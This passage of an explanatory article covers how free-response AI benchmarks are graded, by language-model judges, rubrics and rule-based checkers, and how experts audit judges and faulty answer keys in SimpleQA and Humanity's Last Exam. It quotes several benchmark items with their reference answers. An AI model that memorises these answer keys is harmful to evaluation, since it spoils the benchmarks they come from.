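# Grader discretion in free-response AI benchmarks and how experts check automatic judges

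## How free-form answers are graded automatically

A benchmark is a fixed set of questions or tasks that researchers use to compare AI models. Each question, with its answer key or marking scheme, is an item. In a multiple-choice item, the model picks from a list of options, and a program can grade the choice by comparing its letter with the answer key. In a free-response item, the model writes its own answer, which can be anything from a single number to an essay or a proof, and a grader must decide whether it is right. On many benchmarks, the grader is now a second language model, called the judge.

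Automatic judges make it cheap to grade thousands of answers, but they make mistakes. Some items also leave so much to the grader's judgment that two careful graders could give different grades without either making a mistake. Benchmark developers therefore sometimes ask human experts to regrade a sample of the answers, then compare the experts' grades with the judge's.

### Why benchmarks ask for free-form answers

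Switching to multiple choice doesn't fully solve the problem, because the options often contain clues to the answer. Chandak, Goel and colleagues (2025), in *Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation*, trained a small language model to pick the correct option from the options alone. It scored 41% on MMLU-Pro, an exam-style benchmark with ten options per question, compared with 10% for guessing. On MMMU-Pro, a benchmark of questions about images, it scored 51% without the image or the question. These results show how much information the options contain, but not that an ordinary model uses it. Without the special training, the same model scored only 23% on MMLU-Pro.

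Newer models need no such training. Ovcharov (2026), in *Gated Against One Model, Open to the Next*, took 11,990 four-option items from Ukraine's examination for appellate judges and removed those that Claude Haiku 4.5 answered correctly in at least five of eight tries without seeing the question. GPT-5.6, also without seeing the question, then answered 51.5% of the remaining items correctly, while random guessing would get 25%. Ovcharov found no sign that GPT-5.6 had memorised the exam. It could probably spot wrong options because, in law, they tend to name the wrong authority or a deadline that no statute contains.

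Multiple-choice options help even when the model also sees the question. Raman, Lundy and Leyton-Brown (2025), in *Reasoning Models are Test Exploiters*, tested 27 models on 15 benchmarks and found that large models scored well above their free-text results when they could see the options while reasoning. When models reasoned first and saw the options afterwards, multiple-choice scores remained a good guide to free-text performance.

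It is less clear how much this matters for comparing models. Chandak and colleagues found that rankings changed considerably when models had to write their own answers. *Evaluating Commercial AI Chatbots as News Intermediaries* (2026) tested six models on the same 150 news questions with and without answer options. Scores were lower without options, but the models ranked in broadly the same order.

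When a benchmark drops its multiple-choice options, a grader has to judge whether each answer is correct, and that judgement can greatly affect the score. *What Does Multiple Choice Actually Measure?* (Piercy, Chan and Dyanatkar, 2026) tested Gemini 3.6 Flash on EgoSchema, a benchmark of questions about first-person video. With the options, the model got 80.6% right. Without them, one judge marked 22.6% of its answers correct and another marked 30.2%. But when a separate model matched each free-form answer to the nearest option, 73.9% matched the right one. Much of the drop therefore comes from how strictly the judges graded the answers, and only the rest can come from the model losing the hints that the options gave it.

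### One question from prompt to score

*AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) describes a benchmark of 6,000 short factual questions. One asks for the higher heating value of coal coke (the heat that a given weight of the fuel releases when it burns), in million Btu per short ton, to one decimal place. The reference answer, the one counted as correct, is 24.8.

The model under test receives the question with an instruction to give only the answer, and to say so if it does not know. A program then inserts the question, the reference answer and the model's response (say, "24.8") into a prepared text called the judge prompt. This prompt also defines four possible grades, lists rules for awkward cases such as typing errors in names or missing units, and gives seven worked examples. It ends with a request for a single letter. The judge, here Gemini 2.5 Flash, returns the letter,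 and the program adds it to the tally. Jackson and colleagues chose this judge because its grades came closer to manual human grading than those of three other models they tried.

Their own sample answers to the coke question show the four verdicts, and the scoring rules give each verdict its value.

| Model's response | Verdict | Counts towards accuracy | Counts towards the Omniscience Index |
|---|---|---|---|
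| "24.8" | Correct | 1 | +1 |
| "25" | Partially correct | 0 | 0 |
| "28.0 million Btu per short ton" | Incorrect | 0 | −1 |
| States that it is not certain of the value | Not attempted | 0 | 0 |

Accuracy is the average of the third column over all questions. The Omniscience Index, the benchmark's headline score, is the average of the fourth column times 100, so wrong answers lower the score and abstentions do not. Grok 4 and GPT-5 had the highest accuracy, 39%, but Claude 4.1 Opus led the index with 36% accuracy and a score of 4.8 because it gave fewer wrong answers. The index is also sensitive to small changes in grading. If the judge marked 60 of the 6,000 answers "correct" instead of "partially correct", the index would rise by one point.

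The judge doesn't need to know the subject of the question, because it only compares one short text with another. The judge prompt for the 2,500 very hard academic questions in *Humanity's Last Exam* (Phan, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) includes an instruction not to attempt the problem or argue for any answer other than the key. Comparing answers is usually easier than solving the problem, so a modest model can grade answers to questions it could not answer itself. But because the judge doesn't check the key, any errors in it carry over into the scores.

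### Rubrics, overall marks and programs

A report or a piece of medical advice has no single correct answer, so many benchmarks grade such responses with a rubric, a written list of criteria that earn or lose points. In *LifeSearch* (2026), a benchmark for AI agents that research a topic and write a report, the judge passes or fails each criterion. Human annotators have weighted the criteria by importance, and a report's score is the share of the total weight it earns. The benchmark score is the unweighted average over tasks, so a task with thirty criteria counts the same as a task with five. In *PanCanBench* (2026), which covers pancreatic cancer, a criterion can add up to ten points or subtract up to ten for misleading content. Its rubric writers avoid partial credit wherever they can.

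Grading an answer with a series of yes-or-no questions narrows the judge's discretion but does not eliminate it. *ExecRubrics* (2026) gives "does not overstate certainty" as an example of a criterion too vague to apply without further judgement.

The remaining form of grading is a single overall mark. Chen, Han and colleagues (2026), in *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria*, a survey of rubrics, call this holistic grading, as distinct from scoring each dimension of quality separately or using a list of yes-or-no criteria. Piercy and colleagues used it in their video study. Each judge compared an answer with the text of the correct option and gave it a mark from 0 to 100, and the researchers counted 80 or more as correct. On EgoSchema, the two judges gave Gemini 3.6 Flash almost the same average mark, 58.2 and 58.0, but they spread their marks differently around the cut-off, so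 22.6% of its answers counted as correct under one judge and 30.2% under the other.

When answers have a narrow enough form, a benchmark can use a deterministic checker instead of a judge. This is a program that applies fixed rules and always gives the same answer the same grade. Raman and colleagues wrote one that handles numbers and formulas. For a numerical answer, it rounds the reference answer to as many significant figures as the model gave and checks that the two numbers are equal. For a formula, it uses algebra software to test whether the two expressions are equivalent. Such programs are inexpensive, and anyone can inspect them. They fail on ordinary prose because, as Chandak and colleagues point out, nobody can list every way to word a correct answer.

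Using a checker still requires judgement. Under the rounding rule, "25" would pass as an answer to the coke question, because 24.8 to two significant figures is 25, but AA-Omniscience grades the same response as only partially correct. Raman and colleagues decided how to treat rounding once, in advance, for every answer, whereas a judge may have to decide each time.

### Grader discretion

Now change one detail. The model answers "24.83".

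Suppose a question asks for one decimal place, the key is 24.8, and the answer is 24.83. The AA-Omniscience judge prompt has a rule that a number must be correct to the last significant figure of the key, so "100.2 million" is correct when the key is "100 million". 24.83 is correct under that rule, but a later example in the prompt supports a grade of partially correct. It gives that grade to "28.1 million" when the key is 28, because the answer is more detailed than the question requires. The request for one decimal place perhaps favours the lower grade, but the prompt doesn't specify whether the rule or the example takes precedence. The rounding checker of Raman and colleagues would mark 24.83 as wrong, because 24.8 written to four significant figures is 24.80.

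Grader discretion is the choice left to a grader when the question, reference answer and instructions together do not settle the grade. The response "28.0" leaves no discretion, and a judge that passed it would be wrong. For "24.83", the prompt can justify either "correct" or "partially correct". This discretion comes from the item and its instructions, so a professor of chemical engineering who replaced the judge would also have to choose between the two grades.

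Small gaps in a prompt's wording are enough to give the grader discretion. The judge prompt of Humanity's Last Exam allows "a small margin of error for numerical problems" without specifying how large the margin can be.

Benchmark developers can decide how close a numerical answer must be, rather than leaving that to the judge, by writing an accepted range into the answer key. *SimpleQA Verified* (Haas, Yona and colleagues, 2025) did this when it revised SimpleQA, an earlier set of short factual questions. One question asks how many UN Volunteers served in 2019, and the original key was 8,282. A model answered 8,333, and the judge marked it incorrect. The revised key accepts anything from 8,199 to 8,365, so the same answer became correct. One can disagree with a margin of about 1%, but the benchmark's developers set it, and it is the same for every model.

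### Consistency, accuracy, robustness and fairness

People who call a judge "reliable" may mean any of four things, and a judge can have one of them without the others.

Consistency means that the same answer gets the same grade each time. To test for it, Haas and colleagues had the original SimpleQA judge grade each response ten times with the randomness of its output set high. They then read the responses on which its grades disagreed most. One of these was about how fast the astronomer Annie Jump Cannon could classify stars by 1913. The rate in the answer key was 200 an hour, and the model had answered three a minute, or 180 an hour.

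A judge is accurate if its grades are right, and even a perfectly consistent judge can be inaccurate. When Piercy and colleagues repeated their scoring three times, the typical standard deviation was only 0.03 percentage points. But on NExT-QA, another video benchmark, one judge passed 63.2% of Gemini 3.6 Flash's answers and the other passed 54.0% of the same answers. When the judges disagree about an answer, repeating the scoring cannot show which one is right.

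A grader is robust if irrelevant changes to an answer don't change its grade. A simple program can be less robust than a judge. The scoring programs published with two video benchmarks, EgoSchema and QBench-Video, accept only a bare option letter, so they consistently give no credit to a model that states the right option in a sentence.

For ranking purposes, a judge is fair if its grading errors do not depend on which model wrote the answer. A judge that is harsher on some models than on others can change which one wins, whereas equal harshness lowers every score but leaves the order mostly intact. Uneven grading may have changed the winner on EgoSchema. Under the first judge, a video-searching agent called Deep Video Discovery scored 25.4% and Gemini 3.6 Flash, answering directly, scored 22.6%. Under the second judge, the agent scored 25.6% and Gemini scored 30.2%. Changing the judge therefore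 raised Gemini's score by 7.6 points and the agent's by only 0.2. Chance may explain some of that difference, but if it does not explain all of it, at least one of the judges treated the two systems' answers differently.

Studies of such questions often use two statistics. Percent agreement is the share of answers to which two graders give the same grade. Cohen's kappa measures how far their agreement exceeds chance, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance level. Kappa is useful because percent agreement can make a poor judge look good. If an expert fails 90 answers out of 100, a judge that fails every answer agrees with the expert 90% of the time but has a kappa of 0.

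Either figure measures consistency when calculated between two runs of the same judge, and accuracy when calculated between a judge and a trusted standard. Chandak and colleagues used Scott's pi, a statistic similar to kappa and on the same scale, to compare judges with a rule-based checker on competition mathematics. The model DeepSeek-V3 scored 0.98 when it was given the reference answer and 0.72 when it had to judge correctness without it.

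## Deciding whether a short answer matches the key

When the reference answer is one name or one number, the grader only has to decide whether the response gives the same answer. This is usually obvious, but models may round, convert units, rearrange formulas, add background, leave things out, offer several guesses, hedge, or sometimes deny that the requested fact exists. Unless the instructions cover such responses, the grader has discretion over how to mark them.

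### Rounding, tolerance and units

The AA-Omniscience prompt leaves open whether "24.83" matches a key of 24.8. Other benchmarks have a rule for this. *Multi-Step Tool-Calling over Korean Open Public APIs* (2026) describes a benchmark in which models look things up through Korean public data services. Under its prompt, the judge accepts an answer if the number with more decimals rounds to the one with fewer, so "24.83" would pass. The rule also applies when the key has more decimals, so 3.1 would pass where the key is 3.14159. A model is therefore less likely to be marked wrong if it rounds heavily than if it reports every digit.

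FrontierScience-Olympiad is a set of short-answer science problems. Its judge prompt, reprinted in *Reliable Chain-of-Thought via Prefix Consistency* (2026), accepts a number "within 1 decimal place rounding" of the key and gives 6.69 and 6.7 as an example. The example fits two readings of this wording. It could mean rounding both numbers to one decimal place, which would turn a key of 0.034 into 0.0, or rounding the longer number to one fewer digit.

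A tolerance avoids counting digits. *Execution-grounded evaluation reveals hidden failures in language-model calculations for environmental science* (2026) uses a deterministic checker with a 5% tolerance. An answer a passes if, for at least one accepted value e,

|a − e| / |e| ≤ 0.05.

If e is zero, the checker can't divide by it, so it tests whether |a| is at most 0.05. It can accept several values for problems where two sign conventions are both legitimate.

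A fixed absolute margin can allow a large relative error. LongMemEval tests whether a chat assistant remembers earlier conversations, and its rubric for questions about time accepts an error of one month. Knight, Serpedin and Kurban (2026) point out in *Why Calibrated BM25 Filtering Barely Reduced Context on LongMemEval* that "three months" therefore counts as correct when the key is "two months", although it is 50% too high.

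Units raise a similar problem. The judge prompt for the Korean benchmark allows missing units. This is safe when the question names the unit. In an example from the SimpleQA Verified prompt, "1.74" is an acceptable height because the question asks for metres. It is less safe for angles, where a bare number could be in degrees or radians. When Luong, Hwang and colleagues built IMO-AnswerBench, a set of 400 mathematical olympiad problems with short answers, they added "in degrees" to questions about angles (*Towards Robust Mathematical Reasoning*, 2025).

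Sometimes the unit is part of the answer. *MedPhysBench* (Nusrat, 2026) tests models on calculations that hospital physicists do for radiotherapy and medical imaging. Its grading program converts between units of the same quantity, but it treats the gray and the sievert as different. The gray measures the energy that tissue absorbs, while the sievert also weights that energy by the harm it does. Both are joules per kilogram, so a program that compared only physical dimensions would accept one for the other.

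### Equivalent expressions and missing parts

Mathematical answers often match the key in meaning but not in form. In an example from Luong and colleagues, the key is (−∞, −4) ∪ (−4, ∞) and the model writes "all real numbers except -4". A program that compares strings would mark this answer wrong, and someone would have to translate the English phrase before algebra software could check it.

Loosening the comparison can let wrong answers through. *Hybrid Reinforcement* (2025) compared three rule-based checkers with OpenAI's o3 as a judge. The strictest checker rejected a correct list of four number pairs because the model had put each pair in its own box. The other two checkers and o3 accepted the list, but o3 also gave credit for sets that were only partly correct.

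Whether an incomplete answer earns any credit is a policy choice. Luong and colleagues allow no partial credit. The environmental-science checker passes a problem only if every requested quantity passes. SimpleQA Verified includes an example where "Malia" alone is an incorrect answer to a question asking for the names of Barack Obama's children.

Sometimes the key contains more detail than a correct answer needs. In another example, the question is in which episode two characters of *Grey's Anatomy* legally marry, and the key gives the season, episode number and title. The prompt instructs the judge to accept either the numbers or the title, because either one identifies the episode.

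### Finding the doubtful cases in SimpleQA

OpenAI released SimpleQA in late 2024 with 4,326 questions, and each answer is graded as correct, incorrect or not attempted. Haas and colleagues cut the set to 1,000 questions to make SimpleQA Verified. They removed questions that shared a source or closely resembled one another, questions whose sources conflicted, and questions that all the leading models could answer. Among the similar questions, 119 asked about the founding of Colombian municipalities. They also corrected some of the answer keys.

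They then used the ten repeated grades described earlier to look for responses whose grade the original judge prompt did not settle. The judge's temperature, which controls how randomly a model chooses its words, was 2.0, a very high setting.

Grading each response ten times at a higher temperature than usual is an easy way to find doubtful cases. It does not show how common they are, because the judge's verdicts would vary less at an ordinary temperature. It also misses any response that the judge gets wrong all ten times.

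Four patterns kept recurring:

- **A correct answer with additions.** Asked who governed Assam from 16 February to 27 May 1949, a model correctly named Sri Prakasa, then added that he had served until May 1950.
- **A number that is nearly right.** The star-classifying question is of this kind, with 180 an hour against a key of 200.
- **A claim that the information does not exist or is hard to find.** Asked for the full name of the Colombian footballer Juan Guzmán, born in 1988, a model replied that it could find no such player and suggested reasons why.
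- **A hedge or soft refusal.** Asked how many years a character in the series *Severance* had worked in his department, a model replied that the show gives no exact number, only a sense of a very long time. The key is 7.

The judge was inconsistent about whether the answer was right in the cases of the governor and the stars, and about whether the model had answered at all in the cases of the footballer and the television character.

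That second doubt can matter a great deal for the score. SimpleQA's headline figure, F1, is the harmonic mean of two shares: correct answers among all questions, and correct answers among attempted questions. With N questions, A attempts and C correct answers, it simplifies to

F1 = 2C / (N + A).

If the judge changes a verdict from "incorrect" to "not attempted", A falls by one and F1 rises. How much such changes can raise F1 in total depends on how often a model declines to answer. In the 2025 results, Claude Opus 4 attempted only 35.5% of the questions. It answered 19.2% of all questions correctly and had an F1 of 28.3. If the judge had counted all its non-answers as incorrect, its F1 would have been 19.2. For Gemini 2.5 Pro, which attempted 98.9%, the same change would have lowered its F1 by 0.3 points.

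### New rules for additions and hedges

Haas and colleagues changed the prompt in three ways to settle such cases. The judge now grades only the part of the response that answers the question, and ignores the rest unless it contradicts the key. The answer about Sri Prakasa passes under this rule, and would even if the added date were wrong. If a response mentions several candidates, the judge grades the one it commits to, or marks the response as not attempted if it commits to none. This removes the benefit of listing guesses. The prompt also contains more examples of evasive answers, and it grew from 963 words to 1,124.

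The question about Obama's children, with the key "Malia and Sasha", serves as the worked example for most of these rules.

| Response, in substance | Verdict |
|---|---|
| Most people would say Malia and Sasha, but the model would need to check | Correct |
| Malia, Sasha and Susan | Incorrect |
| Possibly Betsy and Olivia | Incorrect |
| He has no children | Incorrect |
| He has two children; one is Malia, and the model is unsure of the other | Not attempted |
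| Either Malia and Sasha, or Malia and Jackie, or Joey and Malia | Not attempted |
| The model cannot find any information | Not attempted |

Hedging does not change the grade of an answer that commits to something. Saying that a fact does not exist is graded as a wrong answer, while saying that one cannot find it is graded as not attempted. Admitting ignorance can therefore improve the score of an incomplete answer. If the key names two children, "Malia" alone is incorrect, but "Malia" with an admission of not knowing the second child's name is graded as not attempted.

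To ignore additions, the judge must also identify which part of the response is the answer. In LongMemEval, Knight and colleagues found five responses that contained the key only by accident, in general advice. The judge passed these responses, but human graders failed them.

Not all researchers have adopted the new rules. *Mitigating Factual Hallucination in Large Reasoning Models via Mixed-Mode Advantage Regularization* (2026) still uses the older prompt. *Cortex* (2026) grades SimpleQA with a much shorter one, which marks incomplete answers as incorrect and answers too vague to make a factual claim as not attempted. A response that names Malia and admits not knowing the other child could receive either grade.

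*The FACTS Leaderboard* (2025) adds a fourth verdict, "unknown", to the SimpleQA scheme for when the judge is unsure whether the response matches the key. This verdict records uncertainty that the other prompts give the judge no way to report. The leaderboard also averages three grades for each response.

### A range for each number

The older SimpleQA prompt, which *Judging Against the Reference* (2026) reprints, has the same last-significant-figure rule for numbers as AA-Omniscience. If the key is 120k, then 115k and 124k are correct and 113k is not. The tolerance therefore depends on how many significant figures the key happens to have. A key of 120k allows an error of about 4%, while a key of 8,282, with four significant figures, allows almost none.

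Haas and colleagues replaced this rule with ranges like the one for the UN Volunteers, and sorted 201 numerical answers into four classes.

| Class | Typical quantities | Answers | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact match | Counts up to 50, and values that are exact by nature | 89 (44%) | 25 basketball games |
| About ±1% | Measurements and counts from 51 to 10,000 | 84 (42%) | 8,282 volunteers; accepts 8,199 to 8,365 |
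| About ±5% | Quantities above 10,000 | 12 (6%) | 2,111,578 visitors; accepts 2,006,000 to 2,217,157 |
| Excluded | Codes, identifiers and data errors | 16 (8%) | |

The classes are guidelines, and the ranges sometimes depart from them. The key for the length of a cycle race, 105 km, accepts answers from 103 to 107 km, a margin of about 2%. The range for the longitude of Lilongwe, 33.7738, is only 33.7586 to 33.8022, because an error of 1% would put the city many kilometres away.

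The ranges can make grading stricter or leave a result unchanged. In the new prompt's example, answers from 118k to 122k match a key of 120k, so 115k and 124k, which were correct under the old rule, are now incorrect. An answer of 180 stars an hour would still be incorrect with a 1% margin around 200.

Some of the choices are debatable. The Edinburgh Castle question asks for the "exact number" of visitors in 2018. A model answered 2,111,532, which is 46 too low, and few people would object to passing it. But the accepted range also includes answers that are off by 100,000. The margin also jumps at the boundary between classes, from about 100 for a key just below 10,000 to about 500 for a key just above it.

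Adding the ranges raised Gemini 2.5 Pro's F1 from 56.5 to 58.4 on the 1,073 questions that remained at that stage, none of which were removed in this step. The increase corresponds to about 20 more correct answers, although only 96 numerical keys fell into the two classes with a margin. The increase alone does not prove that the new grades are better, but it shows that a rounding rule can change a score by more than the 0.4 points that separated GPT-5 and o3 in the final 2025 results.

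### Checking a judge on olympiad answers

IMO-AnswerBench provides unusually clear evidence that a judge can do this kind of matching well. Its judge, AnswerAutoGrader, is Gemini 2.5 Pro prompted to extract the final answer from a solution and compare it with the key. The judge ignores the reasoning, must try to prove the two answers equal before concluding that they differ, and must fail a solution with no clear final answer.

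Luong and colleagues compared its verdicts with expert human grades on 800 answers, which Gemini 2.5 Pro and o3 had written.

| | Judge: incorrect | Judge: correct |
|---|---|---|
| **Human: incorrect** | 274 | 1 |
| **Human: correct** | 8 | 517 |

The judge and the humans agreed on 791 of the 800 answers, or 98.9%. The paper's text gives this figure as the agreement on correct answers alone, but it is the overall agreement. The judge passed 517 of the 525 answers that the humans considered correct (98.5%) and failed 274 of the 275 that they considered incorrect (99.6%). These counts give a Cohen's kappa of about 0.98. The judge's errors barely affect the average score, which is 64.8% by its grades and 65.6% by the human ones.

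Much of this success comes from how Luong and colleagues prepared the questions. One original problem asks for all integers with a certain property, and the answer is "All powers of 2 and all odd numbers". A model could phrase that in many ways, some of them hard to recognise as equivalent. They changed the question to ask how many such integers there are from 2 to 2,000, which has the single answer 1009. Another problem asked for every possible sequence of 2,025 numbers, and they changed it to ask for the sum of the terms. They also simplified answer keys that mixed notations.

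After this preparation, the judge usually only has to find the final answer in a long solution and recognise it even when the notation differs from the key's, and language models are good at both. Luong and colleagues call this mainly "format matching", in contrast to grading proofs, where the judge must follow the argument.

*KCSAT-ML* (2026) supports the same conclusion with simpler answers. It compared GPT-5's verdicts with exact matching on questions whose keys are whole numbers, and the two agreed on 99.31% of 70,431 responses. The paper reports no systematic tendency in the 483 disagreements, although GPT-5 was more lenient in 351 of them and stricter in 132. The comparison leaves out about a quarter of the 95,072 responses because the exact-matching rules could not extract a final answer from them, and those may well be the harder ones to grade.

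These results apply to answers that a short key can settle. In *LLM-as-a-judge validity is strongly task-dependent across physics assessment formats*, Yeadon, Hardy and colleagues (2026) had models mark answers to 1,151 structured physics questions, most worth one or two marks. Three human markers, who saw only the question and the reference answer, gave identical marks on just 76.7% of the answers. The models' marks were closer to the human ones when the models were given the official solution, but less accurate when they were given a false solution, because they followed it.

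### What fixed rules gain and lose

If matching is this mechanical, a program might do it better. MedPhysBench uses a program instead of a judge. Models put their result and its unit in a box. The program reads the last box or, if there is none, an answer line, the last equation or the last number. It converts the unit and checks whether the value lies within a tolerance band around the reference answer. A response that gives a range or a list of alternatives fails.

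Nusrat derived the tolerance bands from the problems themselves, and they allow for little more than ordinary rounding. He changed the decimal inputs of each problem at random by up to 0.05%, recorded how far the answer moved, and added an allowance for rounding the final result. Then he chose the narrowest of five standard bands that covered the total. The band was 1% for most calculations and 0.5% for radiation beam calibration, where the questions ask for four significant figures.

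The program is as consistent as expected. It accepted all 9,000 test values placed just inside the band and rejected all 9,000 placed just outside it. It also accepted all 7,334 correct values given in a different but equivalent unit. Nusrat regraded all 13,200 responses from the main evaluation, and every grade stayed the same.

The program had to be repaired first. Earlier versions misread harmless formats such as "2.956 mm Al", where "Al" only names the material, aluminium. In a pilot, Nusrat traced every failure of the three strongest models by hand and found that four were the benchmark's fault, three of them because of how the program read the answer. A judge would probably have understood these formats without instructions, but a program needs a rule for each one.

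The program also marks defensible answers wrong if its author did not foresee them. Some questions ask how thick the wall of a treatment room must be but do not specify one factor in the calculation. Nine responses failed because they used the value from the worked examples in the governing report, while the reference answer used another. Three more failed because they followed a rule in the report that differed from the one in the question. If all 12 counted as correct, Gemini 4 Argon's score would rise from 99.5% to 100%. An expert grader might have passed some of them, but fixing the questions is the better remedy.

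An answer inside the band can also come from an incorrect calculation. In the most complex beam-calibration problems, leaving out either of two small correction factors never moved the result outside the band, so the program did not detect the error. A judge given only the final number has the same limitation.

Mathematics checkers that use fixed rules can reject correct answers. *From Accuracy to Robustness* (2025) tested three widely used programs on four sets of problems. When the programs accepted an answer, they were right at least 99% of the time, but they accepted only 78% to 95% of the correct answers, depending on the program and the problems. The study treated GPT-4o's grades as correct, so some of the apparent errors may be GPT-4o's.

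Rule-based programs reject a larger share of correct answers outside mathematics. *Checking the Checkers*, a survey by Gupta and Joshi (2026), reports that they accepted only 35% to 58% of correct answers to general-science questions. It also cites an audit in which 38.5% of 226,000 rejected answers were correct, and had usually been rejected because of differences in language, formatting or notation.

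Gupta and Joshi also report that the result depends heavily on the program's setup. Another audit tested four configurations of common checkers on reference answers rewritten in mathematically identical forms. One configuration accepted 53.8% of the rewrites and another accepted 95.2%, so two research groups using the same checker with different settings may grade differently. The audit also found a setup that accepts answers that are off by one whenever the key is 10,000 or more.

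### Combining rules with a judge

Since fixed rules seldom accept a wrong answer but often reject a right one, some researchers ask a judge to review only the rejections. *Self-Retrospection Distillation* (2026) does this for questions that a model answers by searching. A response that exactly matches an accepted answer passes without review, and the judge decides whether any other response gives a correct answer in different words. This saves money and limits the judge's discretion to the answers that need it. It also means the judge can only raise scores. It can accept a rejected answer, rightly or wrongly, but it cannot overturn an accidental match.

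*ChemArgus* (Guo, Cui and colleagues, 2026) consists of competition-level chemistry problems, each with several subquestions and a list of points to earn. A program checks molecular structures, equations and computed values, while a judge grades explanations of mechanisms and experimental reasoning.

Molecules show why the division makes sense. Chemists often write them in SMILES, a notation that represents a structure as a line of text, and one molecule can have several correct SMILES strings. Ethanol, for example, is both "CCO" and "OCC". Chemistry software can establish that the two are the same molecule, while a judge would have to work it out from the text and might make a mistake with a larger molecule. No such program exists for explanations, so the judge gives a verdict on each point, with its evidence and a level of confidence, and people review the low-confidence verdicts.

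The program in ChemArgus can therefore recognise more correct answers than a string comparison could, without leaving the decision to a judge. But as in MedPhysBench, it covers only the forms of equivalence that its developers built in. There is less evidence to support the judge's part of the grading. Guo and colleagues checked a sample of its verdicts by hand and call the agreement "high", but give no figure. The routing to human reviewers also relies on the judge's own confidence, so a confident but wrong verdict would reach a person only if it fell into the sample or counted as a borderline case.

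## Ambiguous questions and wrong answer keys

In one question from Humanity's Last Exam (HLE), the model must work out which part of the brain is damaged in a patient with a complete oculomotor palsy, a failure of the nerve that moves most of the eye's muscles. The original answer key was the reticular formation, a network of cells that runs through the brainstem. *HLE-Verified* (Zhai, Wang and colleagues, 2026) rechecked the whole exam and changed this key to the midbrain, which contains the nerve's nuclei.

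Before the correction, a judge that followed the key would mark the correct answer "midbrain" wrong. If it relied on its own knowledge of anatomy instead, it might pass the answer, but it would be applying an unwritten standard that another judge might not share. Ambiguous questions cause the same problem because the key records only its author's reading. A model that interprets the question in another reasonable way gets either no credit or credit at the judge's discretion.

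In HLE, the judge must follow the answer key. Phan and colleagues print the judge prompt in their appendix, and it describes the key as "precise and unambiguous". The judge first copies out the model's final answer, then explains any meaningful difference from the key, and finally answers yes or no. It must answer no if there is any ambiguity, so it would have rejected "midbrain".

This choice makes sense for two reasons. HLE's developers accepted an exact-answer question only if every model they tried got it wrong, so the opinion of a judge from the same generation of models was worth little on these questions. A wrong key is also easy to fix, because someone can correct it and regrade every model. If the judge relied on its own judgment instead, there would be nothing to correct.

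### How wrong keys got into the exam

Experts reviewed HLE's questions in two rounds, but they did not have to verify a solution if that would take more than five minutes. The developers also ran a bug bounty and had students audit a sample.

Such checks are more important under the rule that every model must fail a question for it to be accepted, because the rule favours questions with wrong keys. Suppose contributors submit 1,000 questions, 50 of which have wrong keys, and for 80% of the 950 sound questions at least one test model gives the right answer. Only 190 sound questions then survive. Nearly all of the 50 others survive too, because a model that answers them correctly is marked wrong. The share of questions with wrong keys therefore rises from 5% of the submissions to about 21% of the exam.

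FutureHouse, a company that builds AI agents for searching scientific literature, noticed errors in the answer keys when it tested its agents on HLE's biology and chemistry questions. *About 30% of Humanity's Last Exam chemistry/biology answers are likely wrong* (2025), its audit, found that 29% of the text-only questions in these subjects, plus or minus 3.7 points, had answers that directly conflicted with evidence in peer-reviewed papers. FutureHouse blamed HLE's incentives for question writers. The Decoder's *Nearly 29 percent of "Humanity's Last Exam" chemistry/biology answers are wrong* reports that the audit combined human review with AI analysis and that FutureHouse released a vetted subset called HLE Bio/Chem Gold.

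Some of the disputed keys are more perverse than false. In a Hacker News comment on the audit, Metacelsus complained of "gotchas" and quoted a question about which noble gas was the rarest on Earth in 2002, as a share of all terrestrial matter. The key is oganesson, which physicists first made in 2002, a few atoms at a time, and which decays within milliseconds. Most chemists would probably say radon. Oganesson is in the noble-gas column of the periodic table, but theorists expect it to be solid at room temperature, and it's unclear whether a substance that existed for an instant in a laboratory counts as terrestrial matter.

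The 3.7-point margin covers chance variation, not mistakes by the auditors. A paper that conflicts with an answer key doesn't prove the key wrong, since the paper may be mistaken.

Phan and colleagues replied in a later version of their paper, estimating that experts disagree with the key on 15.4% of questions overall and on about 18% in biology, chemistry and health. The second figure would have been 25% with one reviewer per question, a setup they consider close to FutureHouse's. Much of the gap between 18% and 29% may therefore come from how many reviewers must agree before a key counts as doubtful.

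Even the organisers' lower figure of 15.4% matters, because leading models may differ by a few points on this benchmark. Some of this will be legitimate differences between experts rather than errors, but if all of it were wrong keys, a model that always gave the true answer would score about 85%. The organisers also announced HLE-Rolling, a version of the exam they will update as people find errors, so anyone comparing HLE scores will need to know which version each score comes from.

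### Rechecking all 2,500 questions

Zhai and colleagues at Alibaba and its Qwen model team checked the exam in two stages. In the first, outside experts judged each item's question, answer and worked solution separately. Several AI models also tried each question eight times, and a program compared their answers with the key. In-house experts then weighed both kinds of evidence and kept an item unchanged only if they had positive reason to think both the question and answer were sound. This left 668 verified items.

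The second stage dealt with items that looked repairable. Two independent teams of experts each proposed a correction, AI models sometimes proposed others, and in-house experts chose or combined them. The corrections had to preserve what the question was meant to test, and 1,143 items were revised this way. The remaining 689 are labelled "uncertain" and may still be correct. Some depend on an unusual assumption or on a specialism that the reviewers lacked, and the experts could not agree on others.

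Zhai and colleagues sort the defects into five classes for questions and four for answers. Another ten classes cover the worked solutions, which do not affect scores.

| Part | Defect | What is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Question | Semantic error | The wording is ambiguous, contradictory or underspecified |
| Question | Knowledge error | It states something false |
| Question | Missing information | It omits a condition needed to reach a single answer |
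| Question | Theoretical invalidity | It conflicts with accepted theory |
| Question | Format error | Faulty notation or terminology obscures the meaning |
| Answer | Incorrect | It is not the answer to the question |
| Answer | Incomplete | It omits a case, a qualification or a part |
| Answer | Ambiguous or ill-defined | It is too vague to check, or not in the form requested |
| Answer | Format error | Its symbols or units are faulty, though the idea may be right |

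Plainly incorrect reference answers were the most common answer defect in all five subjects the second stage covered, ranging from about 70% of answer defects in chemistry to 97% in biology and medicine. These errors are hard to notice from the grades alone. Repeated grading may expose a vague or incomplete key because the judge's grades vary, but a clear, wrong key leads to the same wrong grade every time.

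Some of the corrections are beyond dispute. One item asks for the dimension of a space in algebraic geometry for every whole number n. The answer key's formula fails for small values of n, and the correct formula is n(n + 1)/2.

A correction in computer science is easier to argue with. In speculative decoding, a fast draft model proposes the next words and a target model accepts or rejects them. The question asks what acceptance rate to expect if, as a sanity check, the same model plays both parts. The acceptance probability for a proposed word is

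r = min(1, P_target / P_draft),

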